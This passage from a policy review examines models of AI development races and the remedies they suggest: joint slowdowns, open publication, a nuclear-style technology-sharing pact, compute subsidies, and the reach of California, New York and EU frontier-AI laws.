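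When the risk is below 33 per cent, the same penalty holds back development that would still have benefited the developers. Han and colleagues find that rewarding careful developers with extra speed avoids this over-regulation. However, their threshold is based only on the developers' own losses. If accidents also hurt the public, a penalty could be justified at a much lower risk.

The main difficulty with a common rule is getting competitors to agree to it and follow it. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's lead, which gives laggards a reason to refuse. A competitor that secretly breaks the rule improves its chance of winning, just as it would in an open race. An agreement among companies to slow down may also look like an illegal cartel. Gan suggests treating agreements about research speed and safety differently from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim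 that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

### Sharing information and technology

Jensen and colleagues concluded from an early version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' work that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly decisive. The corrected calculation for private information weakens that conclusion, because secrecy now looks safer even in a fairly indecisive race. Publishing capabilities is therefore not a dependable remedy by itself.

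The case for monitoring is stronger when competitors can respond to what they see. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both states are far from a usable system, because a leader that knows its rival can't deploy soon has time to work on safety. Near the end, a laggard could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and might deploy an unsafe system at once. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser.

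Sharing the research itself changes incentives more than sharing news about it. In Gan's ideal version of open source, every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so all work from the same knowledge. A laboratory that does more research advances its rivals as fast as itself and gains no advantage. It also makes every laboratory's system more dangerous at once, so it has to consider all of the added hazard instead of a third. The laboratories then choose the same pace as they would under a common rule, without anyone imposing it.

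Real open source falls well short of this. A company that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and one that holds back its best findings has a private reason to hurry. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings without sharing their own, and people who would use the findings to do harm. For a dangerous technology, that risk of misuse may be the best reason not to publish.

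A more selective form of sharing comes from nuclear diplomacy. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact between a leader and a laggard. The laggard stops its own research. In return, each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them the same. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

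The pact removes the loser's share of the risk almost by definition, because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tested. The leader also no longer faces pressure from a close rival to cut corners on safety, although the model does not include a choice of safety level.

According to the public summary of *The IAEA Solution*, when the prize is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of the draft's examples, the pact works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader is so confident of winning that it would rather stop sharing. If defeat is much less harmful, no gap works, because the leader doesn't fear a race enough to share.

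Sharing technology with the laggard can work where paying it to stay out of the race fails. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind every year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this won't agree in the first place. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the pact.

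Secret research can endanger the pact, but Stafford and Trager find that the pact can survive even when the leader cannot observe any of the laggard's research, if the decisive breakthrough is many discoveries away or if accidents are likely or severe. Under those conditions, the laggard gains too little from cheating.

Their historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Soviet draft only prohibited the spread of nuclear weapons, and many countries without them objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The final text of 1968 promised the non-nuclear states access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

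The treaty also illustrates the strongest objection to the pact. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. Separating safe from dangerous technology could be even harder in AI, where the same chips and algorithms serve both, than in nuclear technology, where a power station needs different fuel from a bomb.

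### Subsidising safety or computing power

Jensen and colleagues study a government or supplier that can change the price of computing power. Competitors divide the computing power they buy between safety and performance. In the main version of the model, each competitor can cause a disaster independently, so the loser's safety counts in full.

Cheaper computing power lets competitors buy more safety and more performance. Whether this makes a disaster more likely depends on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster, doubling both kinds of spending leaves those odds unchanged. If doubling performance cuts the odds by more than half, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous, so raising its price for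 everyone would reduce the risk.

A large enough subsidy for one competitor can bring the chance of disaster close to zero. The favoured competitor can win easily while spending heavily on safety, and its rivals have little reason to take risks in a race they can't win. A smaller subsidy may increase the chance of disaster, for example if it helps a laggard catch up and creates a close race in which both competitors cut corners on safety.

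Which competitor to subsidize depends on who can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, subsidizing the more productive competitor is almost always better, because a larger lead lets it take more care. If either competitor can, subsidizing the more productive one may be worse than subsidizing the laggard, because a laggard that falls further behind takes less care. This subsidy is worse when safety and performance conflict only weakly, so that both competitors would otherwise have been fairly careful.

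Helping the competitor that fears a disaster more is also not always best, because its rival may cut safety to keep up. Subsidizing the less fearful competitor instead reduces its need to cut safety, and the more fearful one remains fairly careful anyway. Helping the competitor that thinks safety is harder to achieve is more reliable, but only when the two disagree strongly and the winner alone can cause a disaster.

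Jensen and colleagues reached these conclusions by solving many numerical examples, not by proof. The result for very large subsidies also fails if competitors would want powerful AI even without a rival. In practice, such a subsidy amounts to choosing the winner. A government could do that among its own companies, but a rival state would probably see it as a reason to race harder.

### Whom current laws reach

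California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act places its main duties on developers that have trained very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. The European Union's AI Act mainly uses the amount of computation in training, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

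None of these tests depends on who is ahead. A company in third place has the same duties as the leader if it is large enough, so the laws cover many potential losers. But a small company with a dangerous system can escape the main American duties, and no threshold can cover a developer that operates entirely outside the law's territory.

The laws mostly penalise developers for breaking rules, not for causing harm. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue, and it does not increase with the damage. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the money does not go to the victims of an accident.

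The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to making the responsible party pay. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and people injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence. Rival companies cannot use it to recover their own losses. It also would not cover an accident with a system its developer had never released, which is one way a competitor could cause a disaster without winning the race.
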